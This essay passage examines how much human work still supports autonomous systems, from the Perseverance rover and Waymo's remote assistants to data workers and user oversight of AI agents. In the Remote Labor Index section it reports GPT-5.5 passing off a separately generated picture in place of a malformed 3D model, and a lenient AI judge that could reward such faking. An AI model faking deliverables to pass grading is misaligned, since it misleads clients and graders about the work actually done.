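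The early rovers could do little between instructions. Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004, could move only half a metre before stopping to work out what to do next, according to JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars*. They used their self-driving software for about 5% of their total distance. IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) puts the share at 6.2% for Curiosity, which landed in 2012, and about 90% for Perseverance, which landed in 2021. In October 2026 Perseverance passed Opportunity's record for the longest distance driven on another world. It took five and a half years to cover what Opportunity covered in almost fifteen, according to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026).

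*Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a report by the rover's own engineers, also says that the rover did over 90% of its driving autonomously. But in the report's breakdown of the distance driven up to December 2025, the rover covered only 75% in the mode in which it steers around hazards by itself. For another 23%, it followed the path sent from Earth. The larger figure probably includes stretches where the software assessed the ground but did not choose the route. Even 75% is a large increase from 5%.

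Perseverance now routinely does some tasks that once needed people on Earth. Mars has no GPS, and on a long drive the rover's estimate of its position could be wrong by up to 35 metres. The software would then stop the rover early in case it was close to dangerous ground. Specialists on Earth had to match the rover's pictures to images from orbit and send back its true position, which could take a day or more. In February 2026 the rover began doing this itself. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) reports that the new software takes about two minutes and is accurate to about 25 centimetres.

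This also created work, because people have to send the rover an orbital map of each new region. The software runs on a commercial phone chip without protection from radiation, and Maimone and colleagues found at least 46 unreliable spots in the chip's memory, so engineers wrote a program to avoid them. The new work is almost certainly less than the old, because each map covers many drives and engineers need to write the program only once, whereas specialists used to work out the rover's position after every drive.

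JPL had Anthropic's Claude models choose the waypoints for two rover drives of 210 and 246 metres in December 2025. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. People did less of the route planning on those drives, but two demonstrations are too few to establish how much time a team would save in regular use.

People still set the Perseverance rover's goals. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025), engineers plan each day in detail and mark areas the rover must avoid, and it operates on its own only during the drive, when it looks up to 15 metres ahead. Scientists choose the rocks and sometimes accept risks that the engineers' guidelines advise against. In March 2025 they wanted to grind a sample area into a rock called Great Mountain, although its surface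 was rougher than the guidelines allowed. The drill slipped and the attempt failed.

People also step in when the software cannot handle the terrain. For about two months in spring 2024, Perseverance could not drive itself because the ground was too rocky or sloped by more than 16 degrees, the limit engineers had set before landing. The engineers worked out which limits they could safely relax and rewrote parts of the program. The new version went into use in August 2025, though they left some features off because they had not finished testing them. They had taken several wheel motors out of the rover's test twin on Earth for another experiment.

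The team that operates the rover's driving, arm and drilling has had up to 60 engineers. Between September 2024 and December 2025, 25 people left and the project replaced only 40% of them. In the same period the rover set its record for a single day's drive, 412 metres. Automation does not appear to explain the departures, which Maimone and colleagues attribute to layoffs, budget cuts, a change in remote-working rules, and people leaving for other jobs or study. They also say that staffing problems were delaying the remaining software tests, so the smaller team was putting off work the mission would need later.

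Perseverance almost certainly needs less human work per kilometre than Opportunity did, because it covers ground nearly three times as fast and its team would have to be nearly three times as large to cancel out the gain. Total human work has not fallen towards zero, because the mission has used the time saved to visit more places and collect more samples. The reduction per kilometre is evidence against the strictest version of the redistribution claim, in which every task a machine takes over reappears elsewhere as an equal amount of human work, but it falls far short of showing that a rover could operate without people.

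### Situated autonomy

Mindell's alternative to full autonomy is what he calls situated autonomy, in which a machine acts alone for stretches, but within plans people have made and with infrastructure they maintain. He told MIT News that people, robots and infrastructure all depend on one another, and that the hard part is designing the relationships between them. Perseverance is probably the best example. It drives for hours without help towards a place someone on Earth has picked, using maps and radio links that other people maintain.

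Perseverance is also an example of designers raising self-sufficiency and self-directedness together, as Bradshaw and colleagues recommend. NASA micromanaged its early rovers, but as the software has improved, it has let Perseverance plan much more of its own path, though not choose its destination.

However, the idea could mean only that there is always a person somewhere in the network who sets the goals, watches or repairs, or it could mean that a person should be able to take control at any moment. Mindell often seems to want the second, stronger version. He told IEEE Spectrum that people should be able to turn autonomy on when it helps, "under the control of a human operator", and he wants a car that acts only when its driver wants it to. Perseverance supports the weaker version but is a counterexample to the stronger one, since nobody can take control during a drive.

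At times Mindell makes claims that no set of cases could establish. Hathaway's review highlights the line "Only a rock is truly autonomous" and the idea that a machine entirely independent of human direction would be useless. If a machine has to follow human purposes to count as useful, then no useful machine could ever be fully autonomous, and forty more years of examples would make no difference. This first principle may well be right about machines that choose their own final goals, but an engineer can't use it to decide whether a car needs a driver.

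### Are extreme environments a fair sample?

Mindell thinks that robots in extreme environments show where the rest of automation is heading, but there are good reasons to doubt this. There is only one Perseverance, and it is so expensive that employing a few dozen engineers to run it adds relatively little to the cost. A company with thousands of identical taxis has a much stronger reason to reduce the number of people per vehicle, and it can learn from the experience of the whole fleet. The purpose is different too. A taxi passenger just wants to arrive, but scientists send a robot to a shipwreck or a crater so that they can look at what it finds, and it would make little sense to automate their part of the expedition.

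Other differences make driving on Mars easier to automate than driving in a city. Almost nothing on Mars moves except the rover, which averages about 90 metres an hour and can stop for a day if its software finds no safe path. A car has to deal with cyclists, and stopping in a motorway lane may be the most dangerous thing it could do. So neither the rover's success nor its continued need for people is much evidence about whether a car could drive itself.

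Distance explains much of the pattern. An article in The Space Review observes that machines need hardly any autonomy when their operators are close enough to control them in real time, as in mines or on the deep sea floor. Jason, which had a fibre-optic cable, had almost no autonomy, while Perseverance has a great deal because of its long radio delay. A spacecraft has to land on Mars entirely by itself, because the descent is over before anyone on Earth could respond. Much of Mindell's history may therefore show that people stay in control where a good connection makes that easy, rather than that machines always need them. Cities have good connections, so on this view one would expect driverless cars to have remote helpers, but the history doesn't show how many.

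Mindell told MIT News in 2015 that the fully driverless approach to cars, which Google was then pursuing, would not be the most successful one, for social as well as technical reasons. He allowed for driverless vehicles in controlled places such as Disney World, college campuses and military bases, but elsewhere he wanted a person present to deal with the unexpected. His model was the airliner, whose pilots constantly make small corrections and catch mistakes. In the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, however, the crew mishandled a sudden handover from the autopilot.

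Mindell had a reasonable case at the time. He asked who had demonstrated a fully autonomous car that was safer than a human driver, and nobody had. He also argued that full autonomy requires engineers to understand the task and the environment completely before a trip begins. That is true of a machine that follows a fixed script, but it is too strong a claim for Perseverance, whose engineers do not know where every rock is and rely on the software to find them. Waymo's taxis now carry passengers through ordinary city traffic with nobody in the driver's seat, well outside the settings he allowed for. In the later interview, Mindell told MIT News that the history of technology "does not predict the future".

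## Who keeps a driverless taxi running?

Driverless taxi companies have a much stronger reason than NASA to employ fewer people per vehicle, so their services are a better test of full autonomy. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked seven companies how their staff help self-driving vehicles remotely. The replies from Waymo, Tesla, Motional, Zoox, Nuro, May Mobility and the driverless truck company Aurora (2026) are probably the most detailed public account of this work, although the companies withheld some of the most important figures.

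Waymo calls its service fully autonomous, meaning that its software does all the driving without help in the cities Waymo has chosen. The service still needs people, and Waymo told Markey that they include mechanics, electricians, depot security staff and workers who get the cars ready for passengers.

### How remote assistance works

A remote assistant advises a vehicle that continues to drive itself. At Waymo, when the car's software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a pool of workers, and a matching system assigns it to an available worker qualified to answer that type of question. The software may send a question even when it could confidently continue without an answer. An industry expert told Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2023) for *Shifting, Not Shrinking* that the worker sees the view from the car's cameras, overlaid with readings from its laser sensors,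 and should respond within a couple of seconds.

The software keeps control of the car while it waits for a worker's answer. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, in the vast majority of cases the software resolves the question itself before any answer arrives. If an answer arrives, the software checks it against current sensor data, then uses, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's examples, a worker suggested a path that a cyclist was about to enter, and the car waited for the road to clear. After each request, the worker returns to the pool and helps the next car that needs it.

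Some requests have little to do with driving, such as checking whether a car is clean or whether anyone is still inside. A senior team based in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing. After a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, a remote worker in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board. The child had minor injuries.

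An Aurora truck pulls off the road if nobody responds to it. A Motional car that meets an unfamiliar obstruction stops and proposes a plan, which a worker can approve or replace, for example with two lane changes. Motional also uses the reviewed plans as training data. It told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. The software has probably become much better at getting around obstacles, but we can't tell from these percentages whether the total number of interactions fell.

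### Tesla's remote driving

Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can drive the car as a last resort. They normally give it advice or simple commands, such as a short nudge forwards or backwards. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the system then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla says it allows this so that staff can move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

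Waymo has built a tool that lets a specially trained worker remotely move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph. The company told Senator Markey that nobody had used the tool outside training. Aurora, Motional and May Mobility said that their remote staff cannot drive the vehicles at all.

Without remote driving, someone at the scene may have to move a car that is in the way. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, in which a police officer had to get into a Waymo car and drive it out of the way. The officer did what a taxi driver would have done without being asked, and no count of Waymo's staff would include that work. But a company that allows remote driving has to worry much more about a slow connection or an intruder gaining control of the link.

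### Waymo's staffing

Waymo reported in its blog post *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any given time for its fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles. Roughly half of the assistants are in the United States and half are in the Philippines.

The ratio somewhat overstates how many moving cars each assistant covers, because some of the cars are parked or charging. Waymo's fleet drives over 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If the cars average 20 mph when moving, about 1,200 are in motion at a typical moment. That is 17 per assistant, which is still a very large change from one driver per car.

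These figures also give a rough upper limit on how much help the cars receive. Seventy people on duty around the clock work about 11,800 hours a week, and Waymo provides over 400,000 rides a week. That is less than two minutes of an assistant's time per ride, including time spent waiting for requests. The fleet covers about ten miles per ride, which would take a human driver half an hour at 20 mph. However, an assistant could give a dozen ten-second answers in two minutes, so we can't tell from this limit how often the cars request help.

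It also covers only the assistants, whom Waymo describes as a relatively small part of the staff supporting the fleet. A full count of the human work per ride would have to include everyone who works at the depots.

### What the companies withheld

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that none of the seven companies would disclose how often people intervene. Waymo said the figure was a trade secret that would let competitors see how its engineering was progressing. May Mobility said companies' figures were not comparable and could mislead. Aurora said only that the frequency varies.

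Waymo also argued that the raw number of requests is not a useful measure, since its software resolves most of them alone. That is fair, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions led to a person changing the car's plan, and that figure would have avoided this problem. Waymo said that its requests per mile had fallen materially over time, but without the numbers, an outsider can't check whether its assistants are a shrinking stopgap or a permanent part of the design. Compulsory disclosure would help, but the United States has no federal standards for remote assistance.

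Markey's staff were also worried about latency, the delay in sending information between the car and the worker. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. The report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a similar limit for remote assistance. An extra tenth of a second probably matters little in remote assistance, where the worker needs several seconds to look at the scene and reply, but it matters much more in remote driving. Tesla, whose staff can drive its cars remotely, gave Markey no latency figures.

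The workers in the Philippines caused the most controversy. The San Francisco news site SFist (2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, disclosed at a Senate hearing in February that the company used them. Markey objected that they could be working from outdated information and that hostile actors might take over an overseas centre. SFist also reports that these workers need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Waymo says it trains them on local road rules and reserves the most complex emergencies for its American staff.

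### The school bus in Austin

Every company assured Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The report's main counterexample comes from Austin, and NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of it. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car came towards a school bus that had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law required the car to wait. It was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo car did, but there were no crashes.

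The worker seems to have made a mistake, although the NTSB has not yet determined the cause. Markey's report raises the questions of whether the worker had an American licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information, but neither seems a likely explanation. The worker was in Novi, Michigan, and the stop arms were still out when the car went past, so a slightly outdated picture would have shown the same thing.

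The incident also shows a limit of the safeguard. The software can check a suggested path and reject it if the car's sensors detect a cyclist there. But it sent the question about the bus because it couldn't reliably interpret the scene, so it had much less basis for rejecting a wrong answer. A better rule might be for the car to stay stopped whenever a bus could be loading children, whatever the worker replies, which would make the car safer by reducing the worker's influence.

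The automated part of the system was also at fault. Local schools had reported several similar incidents since the start of the school year, and Waymo had already recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December.

Waymo's position, as Peña told the Senate, is that its assistants "provide guidance, they do not remotely drive the vehicles." Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that Waymo does have remote human drivers "in a very real sense", even though they are not full remote operators. The two sides mostly disagree about what driving includes. If it means only steering and braking, Waymo is right. But a driver also has to decide whether the law allows the car to move, and a person in Michigan made that decision for a car in Austin.

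### From one driver to several jobs

Remote assistants are only part of what replaces a taxi driver. *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions* (Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, 2026) examines the taxi business as a single system of tasks and jobs, whereas earlier research had concentrated on one part of it, such as driving. The study draws on government data on occupations, direct observation, interviews and archival documents. It finds that when software takes over the driving, companies also regroup the remaining tasks into different jobs across the business. It identifies three patterns of change, called distributing, consolidating and scaffolding.

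Kaplan and colleagues' 2023 study describes changes that fit the ordinary meanings of these words. They took 11 robotaxi rides, interviewed 13 experts and compared what they learned with two detailed studies of taxi and ride-hailing drivers. The table shows who did each task.

| Task | Ordinary taxi | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Driver | Vehicle |
| Cleaning, refuelling and start-up | Driver | Service technician |
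| Answering passengers' questions | Driver | Remote assistant and app |
| Responding to accidents and breakdowns | Driver | Field support agent |
| Helping passengers on board | Driver | Nobody |
| Collecting the fare | Driver | App |
| Monitoring the ride from a distance | Nobody | Remote assistant |
| Matching cars to passengers | Dispatch software | App |
| Repairs | Mechanic | Mechanic |

Companies have divided the driver's tasks among technicians, field agents and remote staff. They have also combined several tasks in the job of remote assistant, who may advise the car and remind a passenger to fasten a seat belt. Some companies still employed human dispatchers to spread the cars around a growing service area. The researchers expected that job to dwindle as operations settled down, so it may be temporary.

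Drivers also help disabled passengers and calm disputes in shared rides, and there is no obvious replacement for this work. An interviewee in the 2023 study saw very little technology that could replace "people helping people". Kaplan's dissertation *AI Behind the Wheel* (2024) describes a survey of 1,694 people in the Washington area, who were on average willing to pay extra for autonomous transport only when it came with an attendant. But in a pilot cited in the 2023 study, some women preferred to have nobody else in the car, because taxi or ride-hailing drivers had assaulted them in the past.

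*Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services* (Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, 2024) estimates how many jobs would be lost, which the 2023 study did not. It draws on 27 interviews to build detailed cost models of a traditional taxi service and a robotaxi service. It finds that if work moved from taxis to robotaxis, the number of frontline jobs could fall by 57% to 76%, and the distribution of wages would shift upwards. Labour would still be a significant cost, but robotaxis would be cheaper to operate than ordinary taxis.

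On these estimates, driverless taxis both move human work and reduce it, leaving between 24 and 43 of every 100 frontline jobs. The model covers only frontline work, so it leaves out the engineers who develop the software and the people who label its training data. The number of frontline jobs could recover if cheaper rides raised demand to between 2.3 and 4.2 times its original level.

### How many machines one person can support

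The cost model is very sensitive to the number of vehicles each worker can handle. Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can support at once "fan-out", and they estimate it with a simple formula. If a machine can run alone for a time NT (its "neglect time") and then needs a person for a time IT (its "interaction time"), each cycle lasts NT + IT and occupies the person for IT. One person can therefore support about (NT + IT)/IT machines, or NT/IT + 1.

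For example, if a delivery robot runs alone for 19 minutes and then needs help for 1 minute, the fan-out is 19/1 + 1 = 20. One person could help twenty robots in turn, for a minute each, and then start again. Doubling the time the robot can run alone to 38 minutes raises the fan-out to 39. Halving the time each problem takes to fix has the same effect, so a better screen for the operator can help as much as better software in the robot.

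The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that requests for help never overlap and that the operator never rests. In practice, requests sometimes overlap and robots have to wait. To respond quickly, a company has to leave its operators idle some of the time, so it will assign each of them fewer robots than the formula allows.

Baemin, a South Korean food delivery platform, has published figures on how many people its delivery robots need. Asia Business Daily's *Now Baemin Robots Deliver Even in Parks* describes an earlier service that needed two people per robot, one remote and one on site. Baemin began its current service in Seoul's Gangnam district in February 2025, when each remote operator could oversee two or three robots. Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, reports that one operator can now oversee more than 20, and that interventions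 per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their original level.

Despite the headline, the 99.2% is a share of distance travelled, not journeys, so a robot that needs help at one crossing on every trip could still score that high. Distance is also a poor guide to fan-out. If the robots needed help only 0.8% of the time, the formula would give 125 robots per operator, about six times the reported figure. The gap is probably partly because a stuck robot takes up an operator's time without travelling any distance. Baemin also has only a little over 20 robots in the area, so it can't yet have tested a much higher ratio there.

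The drop in interventions probably doesn't explain the whole improvement either. If each intervention takes as long as before, cutting their number to an eighth would raise the fan-out from 2 or 3 to between 9 and 17. The rest may come from operators no longer having to watch every robot continuously, since the monitoring system now gives them a task only when a robot needs help.

Customers also do some of the work now. The robots deliver along outdoor streets, so customers have to come out and collect orders that a human courier could have brought to them. Baemin is still exploring how to get the robots into lifts and up to people's doors.

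### The San Francisco power cut

Fan-out is an average, and it can be badly misleading when many machines need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and put out the traffic lights at major junctions. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo cars across the city stopped mid-ride, and that people filmed several in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

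Waymo's software can handle a dark traffic light by treating it as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but it occasionally requests confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. These requests would have been an easy extra precaution on an ordinary day, but so many cars sent them at the same time that a backlog formed, and the slow responses added to the congestion.

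In the worked example, if all twenty robots ask for help at the same moment, the last one waits 19 minutes. If a power cut reduces the time each robot can run alone from 19 minutes to 4, the fan-out drops from 20 to 5, and the company needs four times as many operators.

A large fleet is usually easier to staff, because cars with unrelated problems tend to need help at different times. That advantage disappears when one event affects them all. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have had to move certain cars before the rest could get out. Remote assistance that handles each car separately is poorly suited to this.

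Waymo eventually directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. It then began updating the software to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are, and will bring in more of them or take robotaxis out of service if necessary. Waymo's update should help in the next power cut, but Zoox's approach is more likely to work in an unforeseen emergency.

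### Mindell's forecast

In 2015 Mindell doubted that fully driverless cars would be the most successful approach, and he wanted a person on board in ordinary traffic. He was wrong that one was needed. By February 2026 Waymo was providing more than 400,000 paid trips a week in six American cities. Tesla has been slower. It launched its Austin service in June 2025, and Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported only in August 2026 that the cars there seemed to be driving unsupervised.

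Waymo has also produced the evidence of safety that Mindell found missing in 2015. Over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars were in 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Having a person on board does not guarantee safety. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel.

His claim about the most successful approach is harder to judge. Far more cars have driver assistance than can drive themselves, so his preferred approach is still well ahead by sales. His broader view that people would remain in the system has held up well, although remote assistants spend less than two minutes on each ride, a much smaller role than he had in mind.

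## How much human work is behind today's AI agents?

An AI agent depends on people at two stages, not counting the technicians who maintain its data centres. Before release, data workers supply the examples and judgements that its developer trains it on. After release, users tell it what to do, answer its questions and check its work. Companies have published much more about use than about training, where most of the hidden labour is.

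### What data workers do

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of human writing, most of it by people who did not know they were contributing. It can then continue a document but is bad at following instructions. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI addressed this before it released ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the model learned to imitate those answers. The contractors also ranked sets of the model's own answers from best to worst. OpenAI then trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rankings, and adjusted the first model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

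This method uses human judgements efficiently. The contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 requests. The reward model could then score any number of new answers without the contractors' help. People preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

Labeling data is simpler than ranking. A worker might mark the button in a screenshot or record whether a message contains a threat. Other data work is much harder. An expert, such as a tax lawyer, might write a difficult problem, solve it and list the points a good answer must include.

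Agents also need somewhere to practise. An engineer might build a copy of an online shop, write an instruction such as "refund the customer's second order", and add a program that checks the shop's records to see whether the agent did it. The agent can then attempt the task thousands of times. Mechanize, the startup that wants to automate the whole economy, builds such practice tasks. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that Mechanize was offering engineers $500,000 a year to build them.

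### Pay and conditions

Most data workers are contractors, and AI developers usually hire them through intermediaries such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. Their pay varies widely. In 2023 TIME reported that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI, through a firm called Sama, took home less than $2 an hour. In September 2025 the Guardian reported that people who rated the answers of Google's AI through the contractor GlobalLogic started at $16 an hour. A month later, according to Bloomberg, OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models.

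The better-paid jobs are not necessarily secure or comfortable. One rater told the Guardian that her time for each task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, even though she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per answer. WIRED reported that GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 people working on Google's AI during a dispute over conditions, and that internal documents suggested the firm was using raters' work to train an automated replacement. In the same month, Elon Musk's xAI cut about 500 generalist data workers and said it would hire many more specialists, according to Business Insider.

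Developers do not publish how many hours of data work go into a model, but Mercor's figures give a rough idea of the scale. In October 2025 the company said it was paying its experts more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. That comes to around 17,600 hours a day, or the full-time work of about 2,200 people, through one intermediary. Developers seem to be shifting from cheap to expensive judgement, but these reports can't show whether total hours are rising or falling.

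### AI feedback and automatic checks

Developers can replace some of this work with feedback from another AI model. Anthropic researchers introduced the best-known version in *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022). The model being trained wrote two answers to a request that might be harmful. Another model then picked between them using a written principle, such as choosing the less harmful answer. The researchers trained a reward model on many thousands of these choices instead of choices by contractors. People still wrote the principles, about sixteen in all, and ranked answers for helpfulness.

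AI feedback can work about as well as human feedback on simple tasks. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee and colleagues at Google trained one model to summarise text using AI preferences and another using human preferences. People preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to a baseline's 71% of the time, and the human-feedback model's 73% of the time.

Automatic checks remove even more of the human work. When the task is a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a program that has to pass tests, simple software can mark every attempt. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model called R1-Zero this way in 2025, without first showing it any worked examples. Its score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. People had written the problems and answers, but each attempt then required almost no human work. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed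 languages, so for the finished model, R1, DeepSeek had data workers tidy up some of that reasoning for use as training examples.

Automatic checks only work for tasks where software can recognise success, which probably helps explain why agents have improved so unevenly. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compared 43 tests for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, with the work that Americans do. It found that the tests concentrate overwhelmingly on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Legal work made up 0.3% of the examples and management 1.4%, although most of the work in both fields is digital. Wang and colleagues attribute this imbalance to developers choosing convenient tasks, with clear instructions and results that are easy to verify. Management decisions are harder to verify because their results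 may take a year to appear, and even then people may disagree about whether they were good.

An AI judge can fill some of this gap, but it may be too lenient. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to build one for the Remote Labor Index, a test in which AI agents carry out real freelance projects. The researchers tuned the judge on older models until it passed about 3% of their work, as human graders did. When they then tried it on two newer models, it passed 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human graders passed 6.3%. For Anthropic's Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%.

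One of GPT-5.5's projects shows why the judge's task was hard. The client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, malformed model and an attractive picture it had made separately with an image generator. To catch this, the grader has to open the model in professional software and inspect its geometry, but AI judges are weak at the same computer skills as the AI workers.

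The judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, which makes it useful for tracking progress. Reward models also learn from rankings. But a judge that reliably ranks a strong model above a weak one might still score the faked picture above a genuine, uglier one, and training on those scores would teach the agent to fake more pictures. So developers can use AI for many routine judgements, but they still need people to set the standard and check that the judges apply it.

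### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has some of the most detailed figures on how people use agents. It covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by the agents of Anthropic's customers. A tool call is a single action, such as running a piece of code or sending an email. Anthropic also examined its own coding agent, Claude Code, whose sessions it can follow from beginning to end.

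In the sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% looked irreversible. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the calls themselves, so Claude classified each call after reading it in context. When the researchers checked its work by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported a person where there was none. The true figure for visible involvement is therefore probably below 73%. But some customers may have had people review the agent's work later, which Claude could not see.

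The 73% would also include both someone who clicked "approve" once and someone who supervised every step. Agents that make many calls also count for more in the sample, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Irreversible actions add up even at a rate of 0.8%. If they were spread evenly, an agent that made 100 calls to finish a task would take nearly one on average.

People appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests this may be because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and because experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may bring them more of the complex tasks.

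The clearest fall in human work comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times a person intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so people had probably not just given up correcting bad work. But the two figures cover different sets of sessions, and the researchers did not measure how long each intervention took. Anthropic's staff are also unusually good at using its products.

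Among users in general, supervision changed as people gained experience. New users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work that follows each message from the user.)

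These trends are consistent with people changing how they supervise agents. Users who approve every action have little reason to interrupt because they can refuse permission, while those who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong. Anthropic interprets the higher interruption rate as a sign of active monitoring.

That is plausible, but the figures can't show how closely users were watching. About 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user could notice after being away. If experienced users' turns are also 1.8 times as long, they would interrupt no more often per action than beginners. Claude Code also requires approval for each action by default, which leads new users to approve more and interrupt less.

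Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, particularly on complex tasks. In 35% of its stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, in 13% it asked about a vague request, in 12% it needed a password or other access, and in 11% it wanted approval. A more capable model might be better at guessing what a vague request meant, but it would still need a person to grant access or approval, unless they had already done so. About a quarter of these stops therefore depend on permission more than on ability.

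### Who makes the decisions

A count of human interventions weights choosing the project and correcting a typing error equally. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) tries to separate them. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read the record of each session, listed the meaningful decisions and assigned each one to the user or to Claude. It also sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and execution decisions (such as which files to change and what code to write).

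On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. For example, a user might decide to add a button that exports a sales report as a spreadsheet with monthly totals. Claude then decides where the code goes, how to format the file and which commands to run to test it. A typical session had about four turns, and each message from the user led to around ten actions.

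People also did less routine correction over time. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent writing documents and analysing data grew from about 10% to 20%. The estimated value of the average session, based on what similar work costs on a freelance marketplace, rose by 27%. Users of Claude Code may be getting much more done, but they were spending an average of 20 hours a week with it, half of a normal working week.

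Claude Code still needs a person to direct it, but the kind of person who can do this has changed. It seems to be replacing much of the skill of writing code, but not yet the knowledge of what the code is for. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached a success the model could verify, for example from passing tests, 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Knowledge of the subject mattered more than occupation. An accountant who had never programmed but knew exactly which rules a calculation must follow counted as an expert on that task. Experts' messages prompted about 12 actions each, compared with 5 for novices, and sessions by people with at least intermediate knowledge were about twice as likely to reach a verified success.

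The biggest problem with the 70% is that Anthropic studied only interactive sessions, in which a person sends messages during the work. It left out agents that run without a user present, such as one that another program starts every night, although these account for a substantial share of activity. If half of all sessions ran without a user, and nobody made any decisions during them, people's share of planning decisions across all sessions would be 35%. Somebody would still have decided beforehand what the nightly agent should do, but one such decision could cover hundreds of runs. The study therefore gives good evidence about how people and Claude share the work when they work together, but very little evidence about how often they work together.

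### Freelance projects without help

The Remote Labor Index measures what agents can do without help during the task. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it contains 240 projects worth a combined $144,000, which its developers collected from 358 freelancers. The projects include animations, floor plans, jewellery designs and web apps. The agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work, which human graders compare with what a paid professional produced. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

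When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8% less than a year later, and in November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. This is strong evidence that the human share of some paid work is shrinking fast. A client could now use an agent's work in place of a professional's in about two projects out of five, up from almost none a year earlier.

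Better models explain only part of the rise. For the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it in response. Part of the improvement therefore came from automating the review as well as the work.

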